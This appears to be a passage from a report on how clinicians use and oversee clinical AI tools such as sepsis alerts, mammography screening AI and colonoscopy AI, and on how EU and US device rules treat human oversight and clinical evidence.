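| Response entered | Acceptance or override rate | Whether the advice was right |
| Next order | Time from alert to action | Whether the alert prompted the order |
| Later diagnosis or death | Outcomes after each response | Whether the response caused the outcome |

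*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* gives figures for TREWS (the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), a sepsis model from Johns Hopkins University. Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS raised 31,591 alerts. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, or 34% when the alerts they did not evaluate are included.

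Logs rarely contain clinicians' reasons for their actions. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) therefore combined eight months of software records from Kenyan primary care clinics with the views of 42 staff members.

### From 1,000 patients to one useful action

Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). For each system, they chose the threshold at which the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases. At the University of Michigan, 4.1% of the patients in the analysis had sepsis, and the model's specificity was 83%.

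In 1,000 such patients, 41 have sepsis and the model flags about 25 of them. It also flags 17% of the other 959, or about 163. Staff therefore have to check 188 patients to find 25 with sepsis, or 7.5 for each true case.

Finding a true case isn't always useful, because staff may already be treating it. *Addressing the ‘coin flip model’ and the role of ‘process of care’* (Adams, Henry and Saria, 2022) published TREWS data in which clinicians had ordered cultures before the alert for 63% of the sepsis patients. If staff at Michigan already suspected sepsis in 15 of the 25 patients, and the alert led to earlier treatment in 8 of the other 10, they would check about 24 alerts for each patient treated sooner (188 ÷ 8). At five minutes per check, that would take about two hours.

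This calculation counts each patient once, but the model recalculates risk every 15 minutes and can flag the same patient repeatedly. Wong and colleagues also counted every prediction above the threshold at Michigan, and found that sepsis followed within 12 hours for one in 35 and within four hours for one in 69. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a similar gap for the same model: 14.5% of alerts were correct when counted per hospital stay, but about 4% were correct when counted per prediction. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces interruptions but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

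The burden also varies between hospitals. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital can't safely copy another's setting. The 60% figure also overstates Michigan's sensitivity because the analysis excluded 30% of its sepsis cases, which met the criteria within an hour of arrival, before a blood count the model needs was available. If we count those as missed, the model flagged about 42% of all cases.

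### What an acceptance rate can mean

A high acceptance rate can have several explanations. If clinicians accept 90% of a model's recommendations, the model may be right 90% of the time, with clinicians rejecting only its mistakes. It may also be right only 70% of the time, with clinicians accepting most of its mistakes, or it may be recommending what they were about to do anyway. Later diagnoses can reveal over-reliance, and the times of earlier orders can show whether the clinician was already acting before the recommendation appeared.

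A low acknowledgement rate is as hard to interpret as a high one. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this to alert fatigue and workload as well as the model's failures.

The German breast screening study PRAIM avoided much of this ambiguity through its software's design. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a "safety net" alert that appeared only if a radiologist called a mammogram normal and the AI rated it highly suspicious. The radiologist could then change the reading or reject the alert.

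| Stage in the AI group | Mammograms |
|---|---|
| All women screened | 260,739 |
| AI score high enough for an alert | 3,959 |
| Alert shown | 2,233 |
| Alert accepted | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled after an accepted alert | 541 |
| Cancer confirmed | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw. In another 1,726 cases, the software did not show an alert because the radiologist had already found the mammogram suspicious. If it had shown every alert from the start and radiologists had accepted those 1,726 as well, the acceptance rate would have been 71%, but the AI would not have changed any more decisions.

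Radiologists saw about 11 alerts for each cancer found through them. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but two radiologists read every mammogram, so the other reader might have caught some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct. The researchers plan to find out from cancers that appear over two to three years of follow-up.

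### Silent deployment and staggered introduction

Running a model silently before clinicians see it lets a hospital measure how accurate the model is on local patients before alerts change their care, and how quickly staff act without alerts. The hospital can't get either measurement from later logs. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a silent run of Google's mammography AI on 9,266 cases at 12 sites. The new cases differed enough from the earlier test data that the threshold needed recalibrating, which the hospitals could learn without putting any woman at risk.

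Silent testing is especially useful for sepsis because alerts can influence the diagnoses used to judge their accuracy. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and the patient had signs of organ failure. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient with organ failure from another cause, the false alarm is counted as correct. The four health systems couldn't test the new model silently first because they relied on sepsis alerts for patient care. Their sepsis rates didn't change significantly after the switch, which suggests this problem was small.

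Introducing alerts on different wards at different times helps separate their effect from other changes. Suppose a hospital runs a model silently on two wards, then turns on the alerts in one of them. The average time from alert to antibiotics falls from 180 to 140 minutes on that ward, and from 180 to 165 minutes on the other, where the model is still silent. A before-and-after comparison of the first ward would suggest that the alerts saved 40 minutes, but 15 of those probably came from something that affected both wards, so the estimated effect of the alerts is 25 minutes.

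This reasoning assumes that the two wards would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Hospitals can make this assumption more plausible by including many wards and randomizing the order, as in the 45-ward sepsis screening trial. They should also compare all patients who reach the alert threshold, not only those whose doctors responded.

### Two versions of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, reports the results of an independent test on 38,455 hospitalizations. The model had an AUC of 0.63. It flagged 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

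Much of the sepsis model's apparent accuracy came from data that reflected clinicians' own judgments. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall, but in only 63% when researchers used data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% when they used data from before a blood culture order. The model's inputs included antibiotics, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already started treatment.

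The second version, which Epic released in 2022, depends less on clinicians' suspicions. Wong and colleagues found that its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems when they used scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria. It ranged from 0.80 to 0.90 when they used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or lactate (a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis). At every site, the new version performed better than the old one, which now ran silently.

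In the cases it caught, the new model's median lead over the first of these orders ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours. This lead doesn't measure time saved for clinicians, because they could see the alerts and may have placed some of the orders in response, and because an early warning may come before there is anything to treat. Wong and colleagues didn't study deaths. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 healthcare organizations were still using the original.

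### Did prompt responses to TREWS save lives?

The best-known evidence that a sepsis model saves lives comes from a 2022 study of TREWS. It covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. Clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours for 4,220 of them. After adjustment for differences between patients, mortality in this group was 3.3 percentage points lower than among the others (95% CI: 1.7 to 5.1). Patients in the confirmed group also received their first antibiotic order nearly two hours sooner, according to AMA's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*.

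TREWS flagged every patient in both groups, so the study compared prompt responses with slow ones and did not test whether using TREWS improved care. A doctor who already suspects sepsis may confirm the alert while ordering antibiotics. The confirmation would then be quick because the illness was easy to recognize, and the alert would not have affected the patient's treatment.

*Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls* (Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2022) showed how much the way patients are sorted into groups can distort a comparison of their outcomes. The researchers used past records from two health systems and gave each emergency patient an imaginary alert at a random time. If a lactate result above 1 mmol/L was already on record, the patient had a 60% chance of joining the study group. Everyone else became a control. In the first health system, 3.3% of the study group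 and 6.4% of the controls died, compared with 3.6% and 5.1% in the second. The study groups also received antibiotics sooner, although no doctor had seen an alert. The difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for whether a lactate result was present.

Adams and colleagues replied that real doctors wouldn't respond to random alerts in this way. In their own data, the link between earlier suspicion and prompt confirmation was much weaker. Clinicians had ordered lactate before the alert for 73.6% of promptly confirmed patients and 64.6% of the others, and cultures for 70.1% and 51.4%. When Adams and colleagues also adjusted for these orders, the time of day and how busy the unit was, the difference in mortality shrank to 2.7 percentage points (95% CI: 1.1 to 4.5).

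The reply rebuts the strongest version of the criticism but does not resolve the general concern. Adjusting for a few rough signs of suspicion reduced the difference by about a sixth, so better measures might have reduced it further. Bias could also run the other way, because more of the promptly confirmed patients had high lactate, a sign of severe illness. Both teams had commercial ties. Saria was affiliated with the company Bayesian Health, and Nemati and Shashikumar had co-founded a startup, Healcisio.

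*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* still cites TREWS in 2026 as having reduced sepsis deaths, although the TREWS researchers called for large randomized trials to confirm the result. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomized Thai trial of another alert system, in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies of various alert systems and found a 19% lower risk of death with their use. These findings make a benefit from TREWS plausible, but they don't establish its size.

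### Doctors who used the AI less as shifts went on

Clinicians can stop using even an accurate tool within a day. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a prospective study in *Nature Medicine* of SHAKED, a decision aid that combines several language models. The study covered 1,138 patients over four weeks in a busy emergency department, where one unit had the tool and a parallel unit didn't. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate.

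Each additional hour on shift reduced the odds that a doctor would open the tool by 28% (odds ratio 0.72, 95% CI: 0.62 to 0.83). For example, a doctor who opened it for 68% of patients at the start of a shift would be expected to open it for 36% after four hours and 13% after eight. Uptake also fell over the whole study, from 68% to 30%.

Yesil attributes both declines to fatigue, but hours on shift can't easily explain why doctors used the tool less from week to week. Fading novelty may be a better explanation, as with the chart summaries that clinicians opened half as often by the third month. Within a shift, crowding or a change in the mix of patients could matter as much as fatigue. Doctors were more likely to use the tool when consulting radiology (odds ratio 2.98), so they seem to have chosen cases where they expected it to help.

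Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Doctors often did not open the tool, so this result is weak evidence of its effect when they do. Patients seen late in a shift, when doctors may be most likely to make mistakes, got the least help from the tool, which an average uptake figure would not show.

### PRAIM and the choice of when to use AI

A tool's results are also harder to interpret if clinicians choose when to use it. PRAIM covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Each of the 119 radiologists could read any mammogram with the AI software or with their usual software. A woman was in the AI group if at least one of her two readers used the AI.

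Besides providing the safety net, the AI marked more than half of the mammograms as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist, where they could see the label before choosing which software to use. Some radiologists read the "normal" mammograms with the AI and switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious images. As a result, 59.4% of mammograms in the AI group had the "normal" label, compared with 53.3% in the control group. The researchers learned of this habit while collecting data and had to change their analysis.

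To solve this, they estimated the chance, e, that a given pair of radiologists would use AI on a mammogram with a given label. They gave each mammogram in the AI group a weight of 1 − e and each one in the control group a weight of e. If a pair used AI for 900 of 1,000 "normal" mammograms, the 900 count as 90 (900 × 0.1) and the other 100 also count as 90 (100 × 0.9). After weighting, the two groups have the same mix of readers and labels. Mammograms from a pair that always used AI get a weight of zero, because the pair read none without AI to compare them with.

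| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% |
| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

The adjustment more than doubled the apparent gain in detection and turned a large increase in recalls into a slight decrease, so the main conclusion, that AI finds more cancers without more recalls, depends on the adjustment. Eisemann and colleagues got similar results with other methods. They also repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI and found a difference of only 0.8%, but the confidence interval (−9.9% to 11.6%) does not rule out some remaining bias.

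As a separate check, the log shows that the safety net led to the detection of 204 cancers, or 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, which is close to the adjusted gain of 1.0 per 1,000. However, about 0.6 of that gain was in situ cancer, some of which might never have caused harm. The increase in invasive cancers, 0.4 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

The records also contain a possible sign of over-reliance. Among women whose mammograms the AI labeled "normal", radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women in the AI group (0.13 per 1,000) and 25 in 107,164 in the control group (0.23 per 1,000). Radiologists may have looked less carefully at images labeled normal, although chance or their choice of software could also explain the difference. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 16 more cancers in the AI group, far fewer than the 204 they found after safety-net alerts.

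Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on "normal" mammograms and 67 seconds on the others. The difference isn't necessarily time that the AI saved, because normal mammograms are easier to read, and the researchers couldn't time readings in the control group.

### Colonoscopies without AI after its introduction

Records can also show how clinicians perform when the AI is off. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies at four centers that introduced AI in late 2021 to highlight possible polyps on the video. After the introduction, the examination date determined whether a patient's colonoscopy used AI. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

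The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

Zhou mainly objects that the patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. The most visible difference, a rise in the share of men from 38% to 45%, can't explain the drop in detection, because men have more adenomas. But the study didn't report how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. It also had no centers without AI for comparison, so detection may have been falling anyway. Advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, were equally common in both periods, but they were too rare to rule out a change.

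The researchers told The Hospitalist that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior". They also said it was larger at centers with higher initial detection rates. Chance alone would tend to produce a larger drop at those centers, just as it can make weaker radiologists seem to benefit more from AI.

A change in behavior also isn't necessarily a loss of skill. An endoscopist used to the AI's marks may search less actively without them, but could recover quickly. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, call the change "skill reallocation", meaning that clinicians practice less of what the AI does and attend more to other tasks. In a reply printed with their letter, Budzyń and colleagues said the study offers hypotheses, not firm conclusions. They added that if AI makes unaided work worse,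 trials comparing work with and without AI may overestimate its benefit.

A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting decline in polyp detection. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their access to AI. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

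| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The increase with AI was statistically significant only in the inexperienced group. However, that group's odds of finding a polyp were almost the same before and after AI in an analysis that accounted for differences between endoscopists but not between patients (odds ratio 1.03, 95% CI 0.79 to 1.34).

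Both studies may be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI for other patients during the second period, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any effect on the Norwegians' habits could have faded. The Norwegian measure also left out polyps under 5 mm, where a less thorough search might show up first. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. There were also only six of them, too few to rule out a modest decline. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady, but improvement with practice over that time could have hidden a loss.

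Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule periods with the AI switched off. If centers also introduced the AI at different times, the centers still without it would show how much detection changes in its absence.

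## What device rules require and what approved devices have shown

Hospitals can record how clinicians use a device only once they have it. Before it goes on sale, regulators may require the manufacturer to show three things, depending on the law: that a person can oversee the device, for example by rejecting its advice; that the intended users can operate it and read its output without dangerous errors; and that clinicians who use it achieve the benefit the manufacturer claims.

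A sepsis alert could meet the first two demands and fail the third. Every nurse in a usability test might read the alert correctly and find the button that dismisses it. If nurses on the wards then dismiss nearly every alert, they are overseeing the device and operating it correctly, but few if any patients get antibiotics sooner.

| Rule | Main demand | Binding in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Safe operation and clinical benefit | Yes |
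| EU software guidance (MDCG 2020-1) | Clinical benefit | No |
| IEC 62366-1 | Safe operation | No, a voluntary standard |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Oversight | Not for medical devices until August 2028 |
| US rules for some radiology software | Better performance by clinicians | Yes |
| FDA reader-study guidance | Better performance by clinicians | No, though final |
| FDA human factors guidance | Safe operation | No, though final since May 2026 |
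| US law on decision support | Clinicians can review the basis of the advice | Yes, as a condition for escaping device rules |

### European device law

Under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), manufacturers must show that a device is safe, performs as they claim and has a clinical benefit when used as intended. They must also reduce the risk of user errors, taking into account the users' training and where they work. A sepsis alert is meant to be used by a clinician, so the model's accuracy alone supports only part of the manufacturer's claim. But the MDR doesn't require manufacturers to compare how clinicians perform with and without the device. The manufacturer decides how much clinical evidence is enough and, for all but the lowest-risk devices, has to justify this to a notified body, an independent organization that certifies devices.

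The requirements are stricter for class III, the highest class, which includes software that guides decisions where a mistake could cause death or irreversible harm. Manufacturers of these devices normally have to study them in people (a clinical investigation), although the MDR allows exceptions.

The EU's software guidance, MDCG 2020-1, comes from a committee of national regulators and isn't binding. It divides the evidence into three parts, and *CORE-MD clinical risk score for regulatory evaluation* (Rademakers, Biasin and colleagues, 2025) gives their definitions. For a sepsis alert, valid clinical association means the score is related to sepsis. Technical performance means the software computes the score accurately and reliably from the patient's data. Clinical performance means the alert achieves its purpose and so benefits patients. Only clinical performance depends on what clinicians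 do. Rademakers and colleagues say the guidance doesn't comprehensively describe the clinical evidence AI software needs.

To make devices safe to use, manufacturers commonly follow IEC 62366-1, an international standard for usability engineering. They describe the users and the setting, list the errors that could cause harm, and test early designs to find and fix problems. In a final test, representative users attempt the tasks where those errors could occur.

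This process can miss over-reliance. A doctor who correctly reads a wrong risk score and acts on it has used the device as the designer intended, so a usability test may record no error. A test of the model alone would record the wrong score but not the doctor's response. To detect over-reliance, the manufacturer has to include wrong outputs in the final test and count how many users act on them.

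### Article 14 and its delay

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware that they may rely too much on the output. Developers don't have to measure how often clinicians catch the system's errors, so a tool with a clear display and an override button might comply even if clinicians did worse with it than without it.

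Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Van de Sande and colleagues also named time to assess the outputs as a condition for meaningful review, but Article 26 doesn't mention time.

Neither article applies to medical devices yet. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that the high-risk rules cover AI devices that need an outside assessment, because the act lists the EU's device laws in Section A of its Annex I. These duties were due to start in August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on July 8, postponed them to August 2, 2028, mainly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality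 management, had been published by then. Article 14 will therefore not apply to hospitals' AI devices for about another 20 months.

A company that has sold at least one unit of a model in the EU before the deadline can keep selling that model afterward without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. A significant change triggers all the requirements at once, so a company might put off improving its software to avoid them.

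The July regulation could also narrow Article 14. By August 2, 2027, the European Commission has to specify where it will limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for products whose own laws already give equal or better protection. That range includes Article 14 but not Article 26, so the Commission could use this power to ease the developer's duty but not the hospital's. The MDR's rules on user errors overlap with Article 14, but the MDR doesn't explicitly require that a clinician be able to override an AI, which makes it harder to argue that the protection is equal.

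A larger change is still under negotiation. *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) describes a Commission proposal of December 16, 2025 to move the device laws to Section B of Annex I, where Article 14 doesn't apply directly to products. When members of the European Parliament proposed the same move in a separate bill, Health Action International argued in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that AI devices would keep the label "high-risk" but lose any meaningful duties. The industry association MedTech Europe wanted all AI requirements for medical technology handled through the device laws (*AI Act deal lands*, 2026).

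In that bill, which became the July regulation, lawmakers moved only machinery to Section B. They also told the Commission to write matching AI requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. Moving medical devices to Section B need not remove protection if lawmakers attach the same condition. The proposal for medical devices remains open. TÜV-Verband, Germany's association of testing companies, warned against it in September in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026). Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on November 25 that Parliament would vote on the device reform in December. Until Parliament and the EU's governments agree on a text, medical devices stay in Section A with the 2028 date.

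Companies and hospitals must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though under the July amendment they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### US rules and guidance

Most AI devices enter the US market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This often requires no study with clinicians. The main exceptions are in radiology, where binding classification rules require manufacturers of software that marks or characterizes suspicious findings on scans to show that it improves readers' performance. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Performance Assessment* recommends reader studies for this purpose.

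These rules come closest to meeting the third demand, but they require only one of the two comparisons that matter. The manufacturer has to show that readers do better with the software than without it, but not that readers using the software do better than the software alone. In all six settings that Khosravi and Huo reanalyzed, clinicians on average did better with the software than without it, but didn't do better than the software alone.

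The evidence required also depends on what the manufacturer claims the software does. If the software only moves urgent scans up the queue, the manufacturer has to show that it triages effectively, but not that anyone reads the scans more accurately. That is reasonable if radiologists use the flag only to choose which scan to read next. If they also assume an unflagged scan is normal, the software affects diagnoses in a way that the evidence for clearance didn't cover.

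Companies have tried to loosen premarket review. Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, reports that the FDA turned down one such attempt in April, a petition to partly exempt some software from 510(k) review.

In May, the FDA (2026) published its final guidance on human factors information to support safe operation, which it describes as a risk-based framework. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, notes that manufacturers had not always known which devices needed human factors testing, especially in 510(k) submissions. The guidance isn't binding, but a company that ignores it has to convince reviewers another way.

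In January 2025, the FDA released a more specific document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, as a draft marked "Not for Implementation". It has an appendix on usability, and *FDA's Human Factors Expectations* (Henry and Forton, 2026) describes the draft's advice on user interfaces, validation testing and the "human-AI team". The FDA put the final version on its B-list for fiscal 2026, which covers guidance it publishes if resources permit. The human factors guidance on the same list has been published, but the AI guidance still appears to be a draft in December 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027.

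In August 2026, the FDA (2026) also asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper creates no duties. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the paper's basic idea of ranking devices by how independently they act and how serious an error would be.

### When software escapes device rules

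Some decision-support software isn't legally a device in the United States, so its developer owes the FDA none of the three kinds of evidence. Congress created this exemption in 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's final guidance on it. The software must meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyze medical images or certain other signals.
- It displays or analyzes medical information.
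- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

The January 2026 revision relaxed the FDA's approach to software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The agency will not enforce device rules against such software if it meets the other conditions, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* adds that the agency could reverse this choice and now treats automation bias and time pressure as part of the fourth condition.

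Time pressure is the most important factor for sepsis software. According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, software for time-critical decisions is still a device, because a clinician in a hurry is more likely to over-rely on it. An alert to give antibiotics within the hour would therefore normally need FDA review, while a tool that suggests changing long-term blood pressure treatment might not.

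The fourth condition requires that a clinician be able to review the reasons for the advice. The experiments with planted errors give reason to doubt that this is enough. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, highlighting the parts of an X-ray that a biased model had used did little to help clinicians. This result may not apply to exempt software, because X-ray software doesn't qualify for the exemption and written reasons may work better than highlighted images. But a developer can claim the exemption without testing whether clinicians notice when the advice is wrong.

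### The CORE-MD risk score

Rademakers and colleagues propose a scoring system for deciding how much clinical evidence an AI device needs before approval, in which a higher score means more risk. They belong to CORE-MD, an EU-funded project on evidence for high-risk devices.

| Part | Question | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Valid clinical association | How strong is the link to the condition, and how easily can people understand and oversee the output? | 1 to 3 |
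| Technical performance | How widely has the developer tested the software on outside data? | 1 to 3 |
| Clinical performance | How serious is the situation? (non-serious 1, serious 2, critical 3) | 1 to 3 |
| | What does the output do? (inform 1, drive 2, diagnose or treat 3) | 1 to 3 |

The total runs from 4 to 12. A device that scores 4 could go on sale with basic clinical evidence. A randomized trial would probably be needed before the sale of a device that scores 12, such as an autonomous system that recommends treatment for a critical condition and that nobody can oversee. Rademakers and colleagues recommend extended evaluation before approval if the clinical performance score is 5 or more, or if clinical and technical performance together reach 6, because a device with a low total can still carry one serious risk.

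A sepsis tool that drives treatment scores 3 for a critical situation and 2 for its function, and the total of 5 for clinical performance is enough for extended evaluation. The first row of the table below shows the result for this tool after broad testing, and the other rows show how the result changes with the device's purpose and testing.

| Device | Clinical performance | Technical performance | Sum | Extended evaluation under these two rules? |
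|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis tool that drives treatment, broadly tested | 3 + 2 = 5 | 1 | 6 | Yes |
| Sepsis tool that only informs, broadly tested | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1 | 5 | No |
| Sepsis tool that only informs, narrowly tested | 3 + 1 = 4 | 2 | 6 | Yes |
| Tool that suggests treatment for a non-serious condition, broadly tested | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 | 5 | No |
| Tool that informs about a non-serious condition, tested only on the developer's own data | 1 + 1 = 2 | 3 | 5 | No |

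The first two rows could describe the same software. A company might write "informs" in its statement of purpose to avoid a trial, even though nurses will call a doctor whenever the alert sounds. To guard against this, Rademakers and colleagues advise assessors to score the device's most critical possible use, because use in hospitals often drifts from the stated purpose.

The score includes oversight under valid clinical association. If software outlines an organ on a scan, a clinician can see at once whether the outline fits, so the device gets 1 point for easy oversight even if nobody can explain how the model drew it. A risk score that combines 50 measurements in a hidden way would get more points because the clinician can check much less of it.

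A manufacturer's plan to have clinicians verify the output doesn't lower a device's risk score. Rademakers and colleagues give two reasons. The value of the check depends on the expertise of users the manufacturer doesn't know, and no rigorous, repeatable methods yet exist for ensuring that explanations help users recognize bad advice or for preventing automation bias. If a promise of human review made a device low-risk, manufacturers could avoid a clinical study by adding a sentence to the instructions. The US exemption comes closer to accepting such a promise, though it requires the software to show the basis for its recommendations.

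This rule can seem too strict for a company that has tested its device with users. If a developer plants errors in a test with 100 typical users and they catch 90% of the errors, the device gets no credit, although this result is better evidence of effective oversight than the fact that the output is easy to inspect. Rademakers and colleagues say they could adapt the score once suitable methods exist. Experiments with planted errors might become a suitable method if regulators agreed on how many errors to plant and how hard they should be to catch.

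The first part also combines three questions, so two assessors could score the same model differently. For example, a model's output could be strongly associated with sepsis but completely opaque, which fits the 1-point description in one respect and the 3-point description in another. This wouldn't matter for the sepsis tool in the first row, because its clinical performance score already calls for extended evaluation.

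CORE-MD's score has no official status. Its support comes from a panel of clinical experts (33 in the first round and 26 in the second), 80% of whom favored a scoring system. Rademakers and colleagues, who presented it to the EU working groups that write device guidance, want researchers to evaluate it first. One way would be to score devices already on the market and check whether those with high scores have caused more harm. The score doesn't cover large language models, so it can't be used to decide how much evidence a product like Prof. Valmed should have needed. CORE-MD takes several of its definitions from international principles for evaluating medical software. The FDA withdrew its guidance on those principles in January 2026, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness*.

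### What audits of approved devices found

Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the public summaries of 903 devices. They found that 24% of all the devices had no clinical performance study. Among the 505 devices that reported a study, 8% had a prospective study and 2% had a randomized one.

| | Devices | Share of all 903 | Share of the 505 with a study |
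|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a clinical performance study | 505 | 56% | 100% |
| Stated that there was no such study | 218 | 24% | |
| Neither | 180 | 20% | |
| Prospective study | 41 | 5% | 8% |
| Randomized study | 12 | 1% | 2% |

Only about one in 75 of the 903 devices had a randomized study at the time of approval. The share of devices with no study at all could be higher than 24%, because another 20% of the summaries don't state whether there was one.

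Some of these devices may not have needed a clinical study. Software that reduces noise in a scan, for example, makes no diagnosis, and engineers can test much of its performance with standard images. The lack of a study is more worrying for a device that diagnoses cancer, so an audit would be more informative if it reported results separately by device function.

The categories also don't show whether clinicians took part. A retrospective study may be a reader study with 30 radiologists, which is good evidence of how people use the software, while a prospective study may run the model on new patients without showing clinicians the output. An audit could therefore find a prospective study for every device even if none had been tested with clinicians using it.

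An older audit, *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021), comes closer to this question. It found that 126 of 130 FDA-approved AI devices had undergone only retrospective studies, and that most of the evaluations didn't compare clinicians' performance with and without the AI. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021) found no peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy for 64 of 100 products certified in Europe, and evidence of a potential clinical impact for 18. Both audits are five years old, and the number of devices has grown greatly since.

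Another reported figure is that 3 of 1,357 AI devices cleared by the FDA, or 0.2%, were tested on patient outcomes. Its meaning depends on the source of the count. The FDA's summaries describe the evidence at the time of clearance, so a count based on them would miss a trial like MASAI, which reported its results when the software was already in use. A count based on published trials would have to match each trial to the right version of the right device. In both cases the figure covers only patient outcomes, so a device with no outcome trial may still have been tested in a sound reader study.

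No one seems to have counted all the approved devices that manufacturers tested with clinicians. An auditor could start with the radiology categories in which US rules require devices to improve readers' performance, since those devices should all have been tested this way. For the rest, the auditor would have to record whether each device's summary gives results for the model alone, unaided clinicians and assisted clinicians. That would show how often regulators had the figures they need to judge human-in-the-loop efficiency.

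### Evidence before or after release

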